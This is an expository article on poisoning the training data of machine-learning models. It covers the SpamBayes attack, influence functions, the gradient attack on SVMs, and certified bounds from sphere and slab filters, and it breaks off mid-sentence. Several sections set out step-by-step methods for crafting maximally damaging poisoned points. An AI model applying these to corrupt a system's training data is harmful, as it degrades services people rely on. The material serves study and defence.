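# Availability Attacks and Clean-Label Poisoning: How Small Changes to Training Data Degrade Learned Models

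## What data poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding or altering of training examples to change the model trained on them. The attacker usually doesn't need to break into a system, because machine-learning systems routinely take in data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual methods. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send samples directly to a service that learns from its users. In federated learning, where many people's devices jointly train one model, a participant controls all the data on their own device.

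Spam filters are one such service. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed an organisation that retrains the filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive, so anyone can add training data by sending email. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attack messages were spam filled with ordinary words, in one version the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, which raises the spam scores of the ordinary words in them. After retraining, the filter starts sending legitimate mail that contains those words to the spam folder. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set (101 messages added to a mailbox of 10,000),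 the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would do better to switch the filter off at that point.

### Training as loss minimisation

SpamBayes works by counting words. Most of the models in the poisoning literature come out of an optimisation instead, and the theory is easier to state for those. A training set consists of n examples, each with an input x (a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses) and a label y. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

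θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This formula treats a customer's example the same as an attacker's. Minimising loss on the training set is usually justified by assuming that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this assumption stationarity, and an attacker who poisons the training data deliberately violates it.

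The linear classifier is the simplest model to which all this applies. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it computes a weighted sum of the input's features, ⟨θ,x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, and predicts the class that matches the sum's sign. Its decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, lies where the sum is zero, which is a straight line when there are two features.

To train such a classifier one needs a loss, and a common choice is the hinge loss:

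ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩)

The product y⟨θ,x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. An example with a product of 2 has zero hinge loss. One with a product of 0.5 is classified correctly but is too close to the boundary, so its loss is 0.5. One with a product of −3 has a loss of 4. Since every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, the average hinge loss is never smaller than the share of examples the classifier gets wrong, so an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate. The loss itself is unbounded, however. A single point with a product of −99 adds as much loss as two hundred points with a product of 0.5, and attackers exploit the fact that training will change the model a great deal to reduce such a large loss.

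A support vector machine (SVM) is, in its linear form, a classifier that minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨θ,xᵢ⟩) + λ‖θ‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is normally used to keep the model from fitting noise in the training data. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues also proposed such penalties as a defence, reasoning that an adversary has less influence over a model that is less free to fit its data. They described the idea as speculative.

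### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

An attack has a goal, a set of permitted moves and a state of knowledge, and much confusion comes from running these together.

Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. An availability attack, also called an indiscriminate attack, aims to lower overall accuracy on ordinary test data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, liken it to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system useless without taking anything from it. A targeted attack aims to change the predictions on chosen test examples and leave the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues also tested this kind of attack, using the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid sent to the spam folder. They added 100 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and assumed the attacker could guess each word of the target message correctly with probability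 one half. The filter misfiled the target 32% of the time. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, so the attacker needs access to the test inputs as well as the training data.

The meaning of "availability" has changed over time. For Barreno and colleagues in 2006, it meant so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. By the time of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, it usually meant false positives, or harmless inputs wrongly blocked. In the terms of the time, the attack on the rival's bid was therefore a "targeted availability" attack, though the phrase now sounds contradictory. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a recent survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), follows what is now the common usage and treats "availability", "indiscriminate"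 and "untargeted" as synonyms for the goal of making overall performance worse.

An attacker may be able to add new training points, alter existing ones, set the labels, or combine these. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker only add points, because systems constantly collect new reviews, feedback and claims, whereas altering stored data would first require breaking into the system. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) make the same choice for the same reason in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They note that altering data makes more sense when its owner wants to stop others from training on it. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples.

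Clean-label poisoning limits the attacker to poisoned examples that carry the label a careful human would give them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists it in its taxonomy of attacks under "label limit", a capability in which the attacker does not control the labels. This restriction is realistic wherever the defender labels the data by hand. Zhao and colleagues and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) use a slightly different definition, counting an attack as clean-label when it changes the input and keeps the original label. The two definitions agree as long as the change is small. But if an attacker redraws a handwritten 7 until it reads as a 1 and keeps the label "7", the attack is clean-label only under the second definition, because the label is now wrong.

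"Availability" describes an attacker's goal and "clean-label" describes a constraint on the attacker's methods, so one attack can be both. NIST lists clean-label poisoning under availability and also under integrity, its heading for attacks that steer particular predictions. The attack on SpamBayes with the Usenet words was both an availability attack and a clean-label one, because it targeted legitimate mail in general and used spam that was labeled "spam". Clean-label poison can still be conspicuous, as a message containing 90,000 assorted words would have been to anyone who opened it.

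Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, the model's architecture and its training settings, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing except what they can learn by querying the system. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Much of the theory assumes a white-box attacker. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all of the clean training data. They justify this with the principle, which goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should not rely on secrecy for its security. They add that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) concede in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but they argue that a real attacker could collect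 a substitute sample from the same source, and that the full-knowledge case shows the worst that could happen. Barreno and colleagues (2010) would also rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one.

Assuming that the attacker knows everything is reasonable when the result is a defence, because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against those who know less. The assumption is harder to justify when the result is an attack, which may not work without that knowledge. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test data, and they report that existing attacks which use the training data alone are weak and often fail against deep networks. The SpamBayes result is persuasive partly because the attacker needed to know only the language in which the victims write their email.

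### Counting the poison and measuring the damage

The size of an attack is its poison fraction ε, the number of added poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. If a company holds 1,000 honest reviews and an attacker submits 30 more, ε is 3%, though the poison makes up 2.9% of the final set (30 of 1,030 reviews). Steinhardt and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both report ε, whereas Nelson and colleagues report the share of the final set. The two measures are nearly equal at ε = 1%, but at ε = 30% the share of the final set is 23%, so a comparison between papers that ignores the difference is misleading. An attacker who adds points at ε = 100% still leaves half of the final set clean, while one who alters existing points can alter all of them.

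Neither convention accounts for how much each point contains. In the SpamBayes experiments, 204 attack messages were 2% of the mailbox but held about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. Describing the attack as "only 1% of the data" was therefore accurate for the number of messages but badly misleading about the amount of text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the difference in token counts and add that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect.

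The natural measure of damage from an availability attack is the rise in test error, found by training one model on clean data and another with the poison, then comparing them on clean examples that neither has seen. The denominator matters here too. The 36% in the SpamBayes case is a share of legitimate mail only, because the attack had little effect on spam. In a mailbox that is half spam, it comes to about 18% of all mail. The filter can also label a message "unsure", which Nelson and colleagues regarded as nearly as bad for a legitimate message as "spam", since the user has to go and look for the message either way. For a targeted attack, the useful measure is the share of chosen targets that the attacker flips, because such an attack can succeed every time without noticeably changing the overall error.

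### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible faces an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. In a form that combines the formulations of Lu and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues, it reads:

maximise over D_p: L(θ̂; D_val)

subject to θ̂ ∈ argmin over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), with D_p ⊆ F and |D_p| = εn

L(θ; S) is the average loss of the model θ on a set of examples S. D_c is the clean training set of n points, and D_p is the poisoned set. The feasible set F contains every point the attacker can submit, given the format of the data and any filter applied before training. D_val is a validation set that the attacker holds back to stand in for the test data. In the first line, the attacker chooses D_p to make the victim's trained model, θ̂, perform as badly as possible on ordinary examples. In the second line, the victim gets θ̂ by training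 on the clean and poisoned data together.

The attacker's goal is in the first line of the problem, and the permitted changes to the training data are defined by F. For a targeted attack, the goal becomes minimising the loss on a single test example, measured against the label the attacker wants. A clean-label restriction goes into F, for instance as a rule that each poisoned image must stay within a small distance of a correctly labelled original.

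The problem is hard because D_p appears in the first line only through θ̂. To tell whether a small shift in one poisoned point would do more harm, the attacker has to know how the shift would change the trained model. By the chain rule, the shift's effect on the validation loss is the product of the rate at which the loss changes with the model and the rate at which the trained model changes with the poisoned point. Only the first rate is easy to compute. For SVMs, Biggio and colleagues could compute the second exactly under certain conditions. They maximised the hinge loss on the validation set instead of the error count, because the error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

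The attacker's optimization problem is also non-convex, so gradient steps may find a good attack without finding the best one. The damage measured in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on what the worst attacker could do. A defence that survives every published attack may still fail against a new one, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out. Ruling that out requires a certificate, which is a proved bound on the damage from any attack of a stated size and kind.

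### Work before 2012

In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied learning from examples of which an adversary controls a fixed share, and proved a limit on the share a learner can tolerate. NIST dates the first practical poisoning attacks to 2006, against systems that learn to recognise computer worms. In one attack from that period, which Barreno and colleagues describe in their 2010 review, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok made a machine on the network behave as though it were infected and then send traffic resembling legitimate requests, so that the detector learned rules that blocked the real ones. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes: whether they influence training or only probe the finished model, whether they let hostile inputs through or make the system unusable, and whether they are targeted or indiscriminate. The SpamBayes attacks followed in 2008,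 and studies of poisoned anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag the rest, followed in 2009 and 2010. When Biggio and colleagues took up the SVM in 2012, they wrote that earlier poisoning research had covered only simple anomaly detection methods. That description leaves out the SpamBayes attacks, even though Nelson was an author of both papers. The SVM work differed from the earlier attacks because the attacker could calculate where a poisoned point would do the most harm.

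## How one added training point moves a decision boundary

The effect of poison is easiest to follow in a classifier that uses a single number as input. Suppose its training data has 100 points labelled "−" with an average of −1 and 100 labelled "+" with an average of +1, and each class has a variance of 1. The classifier sets its cutoff halfway between the two averages, at 0, and labels everything below it "−" and everything above it "+". If both classes follow a bell curve, it mislabels 15.9% of new examples, which is the lowest error rate any cutoff could achieve.

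An attacker now adds three points at +50 and labels them "−", for a poison fraction ε of 1.5%. The average of the "−" class moves from −1 to (100 × (−1) + 3 × 50)/103, or 0.49, and the cut moves from 0 to 0.74. About 40% of the "+" class now lies below the cut, while only 4% of the "−" class lies above it, so the overall error rises to about 22%. If the attacker puts the same three points at +3 instead, the cut moves only to 0.06 and the error stays at 15.9% to one decimal place.

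Both cases have the same number of poisoned points with the same labels, and only the points' leverage differs. In general, k points labelled "−" at position a move the cut by k(a + 1)/(2(100 + k)). The formula doesn't limit a, so an attacker who can add only a few points can still move the cut far. A single point at +1,000 would move it to almost 5, where the classifier labels practically every example "−" and gets half of them wrong. We therefore can't infer much about the possible damage from the fraction of poisoned points unless their positions are restricted.

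The error also grows faster than the shift. The points at +50 move the cut about 13 times as far as the points at +3, but they add about 150 times as much error. The clean cut minimizes the error, and the error curve is nearly flat close to this minimum because a small shift adds mistakes on "+" examples but avoids almost as many on "−" examples. So an attacker who can move the boundary only slightly does very little to overall accuracy, but can still change the prediction for a test example right beside the cut.

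### Influence functions

Most models have no simple formula like the one for class averages, and retraining for every candidate point is slow. Statisticians have used an approximation called the influence function since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into wider use in machine learning.

Let R(θ) be the average loss on the n clean training points, with any penalty included, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give a new point z a small weight w in the objective:

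θ̂_w = argmin over θ of R(θ) + w ℓ(θ; z)

A weight of w = 1/n counts z as one more training example. At a minimum the objective has zero slope in every direction, so, writing ∇ for the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each parameter),

∇R(θ̂_w) + w ∇ℓ(θ̂_w; z) = 0

When w is small, θ̂_w is close to θ̂, and the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + H(θ̂_w − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. Since θ̂ minimises R, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Solving for the change in the parameters and setting w = 1/n gives

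θ̂_new − θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

The chain rule turns this into the change in the loss on a test example:

change in ℓ(z_test) ≈ −(1/n) ∇ℓ(θ̂; z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; z)

We can check the formula on the class averages. An average minimises half the mean squared distance to the data, so for the "−" class H is 1, and the gradient for a new point at +50 is −1 − 50 = −51. With n = 100, the formula predicts that each such point raises the average by 0.51, so three would raise it by 1.53. They actually raise it by 1.49. The prediction is slightly too high because it leaves out the curvature that the new points add to the loss.

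In that example H is a single number, but in a model with many parameters it describes how sharply the loss on the existing data rises as the model moves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe H as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the training data vary a lot, a small change in the model raises the loss a lot, so the resistance is high. In a direction where they hardly vary, the loss is almost flat, H⁻¹ is large, and one new point can move the model a long way.

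The remaining factor, ∇ℓ(θ̂; z), is the pull of the new point. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, it equals −(1 − p)yx, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label y. The pull is almost zero when the model already classifies the point correctly and confidently, but its size approaches the length of x when the label is surprising, meaning that p is near 0. Outliers can therefore dominate the parameters, as Koh and Liang note. Since 1 − p can't exceed 1, once p is near 0 an attacker can increase the pull much further only by making x larger, which is the same leverage as before.

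Koh and Liang tested the formula on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression on 55,000 images, took the 500 with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. When they left H out of the formula for a classifier of 1s and 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared to help, although many of them did harm.

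The formula also suggests why availability attacks are harder than targeted ones. A model trained on plenty of clean data is close to the minimum of both the training loss and the average test loss, so the gradient of the average test loss is nearly zero. Any small poison therefore has almost no first-order effect on that average, as with the three points at +3. The gradient of the loss on a single test example is usually well away from zero, so the same poison can change that loss much more.

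### When the approximation fails

The derivation assumes a small change, which is reasonable for one ordinary point among thousands but doubtful for several per cent of the data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested larger changes in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and, for each, picked 1,700 groups of training points, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. In most groups, the points had something in common. The predicted effects of removing the groups ranked them almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small.

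Much of this error comes from using the old H. Removing points also removes their resistance, so the model moves further than the formula predicts. Koh and colleagues got accurate estimates once they recomputed H without the removed group. In the class-average example, the formula overestimated the movement because added points also add resistance. The ranking is still useful to an attacker, who mainly wants to know which points would do the most harm, but it isn't guaranteed. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the pattern does not hold.

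A loss with a kink causes a different problem. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and H contains no information about how close a point is to the kink. When Koh and Liang applied the formula directly to an SVM, it considerably overestimated the influence of training points. They then kept the weights from the original loss but computed the influence with a slightly rounded hinge, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

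Neural networks are the hardest case because their loss is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training finds the same lowest value wherever it starts, and with a suitable penalty there is exactly one solution. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small network with 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports experiments in which the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

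Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence-function predictions with the results of two kinds of retraining for five networks on MNIST. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from the original starting weights, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued from the trained weights, as Koh and Liang had done. These results don't flatly contradict the earlier correlation of 0.86, because Koh and Liang checked the 100 most influential points, whereas Bae and colleagues used larger networks and deleted randomly chosen examples, most of which probably matter very little.

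Bae and colleagues found that most of the mismatch arises because the influence formula and retraining measure different things, and only a little comes from errors in the calculation. Retraining can end in a different minimum, and its result also includes the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the deleted example. The formula instead approximates how a trained network would change if one example were removed while the network's weights and other predictions stayed close to what they were. The formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with that quantity. Bae and colleagues suggest that this quantity can serve many of the purposes for which people use influence functions, including poisoning. That seems plausible when the victim continues training an existing network. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker needs to predict the outcome of a new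 training run, and the formula did worst at that.

### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues worked out how a poisoned point affects an SVM five years before Koh and Liang's paper. They avoided the kink in the hinge loss by differentiating the conditions that an SVM's solution must satisfy.

An SVM computes a score f(x) = ⟨θ,x⟩ + b, where b shifts the boundary away from the origin. Its weights are a sum over the training points, θ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and each αᵢ lies between 0 and a cap C, which is larger when the penalty on big weights is weaker. At the solution, the position of a point determines its αᵢ:

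- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is greater than 1, the point is safely on its own side and αᵢ is 0. Deleting it would change nothing.
- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1, the point lies on the margin and αᵢ can take a value between 0 and C.
- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is less than 1, the point has a positive hinge loss and αᵢ equals C.

The αᵢ must also have the same total in each class, so that Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Together these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem.

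If the poisoned point x_c moves by a tiny amount, and no point passes from one group to another, then the points on the margin have to stay on it and the classes have to stay in balance. That gives one linear equation for each margin point and one for the balance. The unknowns are the changes in the margin points' α values and in b, so there are exactly as many equations as unknowns. Solving them tells the attacker how the boundary will respond, without retraining. The attack uses this result repeatedly:

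1. The attacker copies a training example from one class, such as an image of a 7, and gives the copy the label of the other class, "1".
2. The attacker trains the SVM on the clean data together with this mislabelled copy.
3. By solving the linear equations, the attacker finds how the boundary would respond to a small change in each pixel of the copy, and from that how the hinge loss on a separate validation set would change.
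4. The attacker moves the copy a small step in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest.
5. The attacker retrains the SVM and repeats the last two steps until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while every point stays in its group. If the poisoned point starts too close to the region where its false label would be right, it can cross the margin during the attack. Its α, written α_c, then falls to 0. The whole gradient is proportional to α_c, so it vanishes too and the attack gets stuck.

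The cap on α_c means that the poisoned point can contribute at most C times its own length to θ. A linear SVM does not limit that length, so the cap alone does not limit the attacker. Biggio and colleagues found that the validation loss could grow without bound as the point moved away, so they had to confine the point to a box. In a two-dimensional test with 25 training points per class, centred at −1.5 and +1.5, the attack drove the point into a corner of the box, as expected from the class-mean example. Against an SVM with a radial kernel, the attack instead stopped at a local maximum of the validation loss inside the box. This kernel allows a curved boundary and compares points by a similarity that fades with distance, so a very distant point has almost no effect on the rest of the data.

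Biggio and colleagues then attacked linear SVMs trained to tell apart two handwritten digits from MNIST (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0). Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. In the runs they present, one poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts from a mislabelled copy of a randomly chosen image, so the error at its first step is the error caused by a label flip alone. The final error was much higher, but an attacker who searched for the most harmful image to flip would presumably have done more damage than a random flip did.

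A later chapter by some of the same researchers, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), reports that each single-image result was the best of five attempts from different starting points. In a further experiment, they added several poisoned images, used no restarts, and averaged the results over many randomly drawn training sets. The attacker then had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. An attacker who knows the training data can try five starting points and submit the best image, so the single-image figure fairly represents what such an attacker can sometimes achieve, but not the typical effect of one bad example.

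The training sets were also tiny. The classifier had 784 weights, one per pixel, and only 100 images to determine them. In most directions, little or nothing constrained the weights except the penalty on large ones. Biggio and colleagues attribute the high variance of their results to the small samples, and all their digit experiments used training sets of this size. The validation error also tended to exceed the test error, so part of the apparent damage was specific to the 500 images the attacker had optimised against.

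The attacker in these experiments knew the exact training set, and in 2014 Biggio and colleagues still listed a test with a substitute sample as future work. They also let the attacker set the label, which they acknowledge is unrealistic where a trusted person does the labelling. The attack was not clean-label, because the poisoned images had wrong labels. The changes to the images would also have been fairly easy to notice. The 7 labelled "1" became blurred, with a straighter lower stroke, and the 4 labelled "0" acquired a ring of noise.

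In 2014, Biggio and colleagues suggested replacing the hinge loss with one that levels off, to limit how much any single point can influence the model. Training is then no longer convex, so it is slower and is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

### The general form for convex learners

Nothing in this method is peculiar to the SVM. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, set it out for any learner that minimises a convex objective, with or without constraints. Their attacker turns the original data D₀ into D so as to

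minimise over D: risk(θ̂_D) + effort(D, D₀)

where θ̂_D is the model that the victim learns from D. The first term is low when the model suits the attacker. Choosing the negative of the validation loss would give an availability attack, while Mei and Zhu's own experiments steer the victim towards a particular model. The second term makes large changes to the data costly, since they are easier to detect.

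This is a bilevel problem, and Mei and Zhu reduce it to a single level by replacing the victim's training with its KKT conditions. Written as a system of equations g(D, θ) = 0, these conditions define the trained model as a function of the data, even though nobody can write that function down. The implicit function theorem then gives its derivative:

∂θ/∂D = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂g/∂D)

For a smooth learner without constraints, g is the gradient of the training loss and ∂g/∂θ is the Hessian of that loss, so the expression is again the influence function, applied to a change in existing data. For the SVM, it gives linear equations like those Biggio and colleagues solved. Koh and Liang later confirmed that, for continuous data, an attack based on influence functions is mathematically equivalent to these two earlier attacks.

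The theorem requires that g be smooth and that ∂g/∂θ be invertible, and the data must be able to change continuously, so Mei and Zhu leave out attacks that flip labels. The word "optimal" in their title is slightly too strong, because gradient descent does not always find the best attack. In some of their cases, though, they can calculate the best attack exactly.

One example uses the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted by least squares falls by 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming, and an attacker wants to flatten it by altering the recorded numbers. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters almost every year slightly, removing days from the early years and adding them to the later ones. No year changes by more than 5 days if the slope is exactly −0.1. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes,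 the best attack changes only the last year. Years at the ends of the series affect the slope most, but the attacker still has to add about 170 days of ice to that one year.

In two further experiments, Mei and Zhu let the attacker alter the features of every training example. One attack made an SVM classify wines almost entirely by their alcohol content, and the other made a logistic-regression spam filter give no weight to the word "credit". Both attacks succeeded with roughly 30–40% less effort than a simple baseline.

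Mei and Zhu left defences for future work, but they suggested inspecting the data most likely to have been altered, such as the extreme year in the lake record. An outlier filter automates that inspection. It would easily catch three points at +50 in a class centred on −1, but it would need a much tighter threshold to catch them at +3.

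## Bounding the damage of every attack on a linear classifier

An outlier filter that stops every published attack may still fail against a new one, because an attacker could submit a practically unlimited number of sets of poisoned points, and each known method searches only some of them.

In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to bound the damage of all attacks of a given size. They consider a defender who discards every training point outside a feasible set F and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Their method takes a clean dataset, a filter and a poison fraction ε, and calculates an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attack can cause. It also produces an attack, which often does nearly as much damage as the limit. If the limit is low, no attack of that size could get past the filter and do serious harm. If the attack does a lot of damage, the filter isn't good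 enough. If the limit is high but the attack is weak, the method doesn't show whether the filter is good enough.

### The sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters that compare each training point with the average of the class it is labelled with. The sphere filter removes a point that lies too far from this average in any direction. The slab filter measures the distance only along the line between the two class averages. In symbols, the filters keep a point (x, y) if

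sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

slab: |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

where μ_y is the average of class y, μ_−y is the average of the other class, and r_y and s_y are thresholds. Steinhardt and colleagues put each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter by itself discards 30% of the clean points.

The sphere filter is weak when the inputs have many features. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the class averages are 2 units apart. A typical point then lies about 10 units from its class average (the square root of 100), so the sphere needs a radius of about 10 to keep such points. An attacker can use all of this distance along the line between the averages and put a point labelled "−" 8 units beyond the average of the "+" class. The slab filter would easily remove this point, because ordinary points lie only about 1 unit from their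 class average along that line. But the slab filter isn't enough on its own either, because it places no limit on the other 99 directions.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, gives some idea of what each filter contributes. It reports a gradient attack with ε = 1% on MNIST-1-7, the images of 1s and 7s from the MNIST digits. The attack raised the test error from 0.7% to 4% without the slab filter, but had no appreciable effect when it had to evade the slab filter as well as the others. The paper calls the sphere filter essential because without it an attacker can change the model arbitrarily.

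Both filters need the class averages. An oracle filter uses the true averages of the underlying distribution, which an attacker cannot influence. No real defender knows these averages, but the oracle is a useful test case because a realistic filter is unlikely to stop an attack that gets past it. A data-dependent filter estimates the averages from the training data, including the poison, so the attacker can shift them. The bound is easiest to derive for a filter that the attacker cannot influence, such as the oracle or a rule that accepts only documents made up of approved words.

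### Deriving the bound

As before, L(θ; S) is the average loss of model θ on a set S, D_c is the clean data and D_p the poison. The attacker gains nothing from points that the filter will remove, so we can assume that all εn poisoned points lie in F. Let θ̂ be the model that the defender ends up with. The derivation starts by replacing its test loss with its loss on the clean training data:

test loss of θ̂ ≈ L(θ̂; D_c)

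The hinge loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points can only make the right-hand side larger:

L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ L(θ̂; D_c) + ε L(θ̂; D_p)

The new right-hand side is almost the quantity that the defender minimises in training. The only difference is that the filter also removes some clean points. If we ignore those removals, the defender's model has the lowest combined loss of any model:

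L(θ̂; D_c) + ε L(θ̂; D_p) ≈ min over θ of [L(θ; D_c) + ε L(θ; D_p)]

Finally, the average loss on the poisoned points cannot be greater than the loss on the worst point in F. This gives the bound:

test loss ≲ min over θ of [L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The formula no longer contains D_p, so the bound covers every attack that the filter lets through. The bound is the smallest value of the expression in the brackets, U(θ). Since U(θ) is a valid bound for any θ, a defender who stops the minimisation early gets a looser bound that is still valid.

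Suppose a model has a clean hinge loss of 0.03 and the worst point in F has a loss of 1.5 under this model. With ε = 0.03, U is 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075. The average hinge loss is at least the error rate, so an attack of this size can cause an error of at most about 7.5%.

With the sphere filter alone, the worst loss in class y is 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖, provided this is positive. If y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ is 2 and r_y‖θ‖ is 2.5, the worst loss is 1.5, as in the example. A low bound therefore requires a model that classifies the class averages confidently with a small r_y‖θ‖. With no filter and no limits on the input, the worst loss is infinite for every model except θ = 0. That model has a hinge loss of 1 on every point, so its bound is 1 + ε, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

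The formula also shows how much of the damage comes from using the hinge loss. If the defender could minimise the number of errors instead, the worst loss of any point would be 1, and an attacker with ε = 3% could add at most 3 percentage points to the training error, as Koh and colleagues also observe. But minimising the error count is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. The filter is a practical alternative because it keeps the hinge loss from growing without limit.

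### What each step costs

Replacing test loss with training loss is safe only if the model doesn't overfit. The attacker has seen the clean data and could look for a model that does well on them and badly on new examples. Steinhardt and colleagues rule this out by limiting the length of θ to some number ρ. A standard theorem then guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the training and test losses of every permitted model differ by no more than

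ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

where R is the largest length of any input. For the 13,007 training images in MNIST-1-7 and 95% confidence, the expression in the parentheses is about 0.028. With ρR = 10, the permitted difference would be 0.28, or several times the certified losses reported below. The theorem covers the worst case and the real difference is usually much smaller, but the published certificates do not include this term. They assume that it is negligible.

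Ignoring the clean points that the filter removes is harmless if they hardly affect the model. Steinhardt and colleagues expect this when the filter is not too aggressive, but their own combined sphere and slab filters discard at least 30% of the clean data. Koh and colleagues mention in a footnote that an attacker might also place poison so that the filter removes particularly useful clean points. This can happen only when the filter depends on the data.

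Adding the loss on the poisoned points always gives a valid bound, but the bound can be too pessimistic. When ε is small, the defender's model may fit the clean points but not the poisoned ones. The high loss on the poisoned points then raises the bound, although it does no damage. The bound is tightest when the model fits the poisoned points well, because the added term is then close to zero.

### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

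To find the smallest U(θ), Steinhardt and colleagues treat training as a repeated game between a model and an attacker. They start with θ = 0 and play εn rounds, one for each poisoned point that the attacker may add:

1. Find the point in F with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U for the current model from the clean loss and the loss of this point. Keep the lowest value so far, U*.
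3. Move the model a small step in the direction that lowers the clean loss plus ε times the loss of the new point, while keeping the length of θ within ρ.

For an SVM, the worst point is the one that maximises the hinge loss, which means making y⟨θ,x⟩ as small as possible within the sphere and slab. This is a quadratic program that standard software can solve, and the algorithm solves it once for each label.

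After the last round, U* is the bound and the collected points are the candidate attack. To evaluate the attack, we can train an SVM on the clean data and these points together. The SVM's combined loss, L(θ; D_c) + ε L(θ; D_p), is a lower limit on the combined loss the best attack could cause, and U* is an upper limit. If the two are close, both the bound and the attack are nearly optimal.

They do come close for convex losses, for a reason that comes from the theory of online learning. In every round, the current model faces the point that is worst for it, so its combined loss in that round is exactly U. The average over all rounds is therefore at least U*. Now take the single model that would have done best against the whole sequence of points. Its average combined loss is the loss that the victim reaches by training on the clean data and the attack. The difference between these two averages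 is the average regret, so

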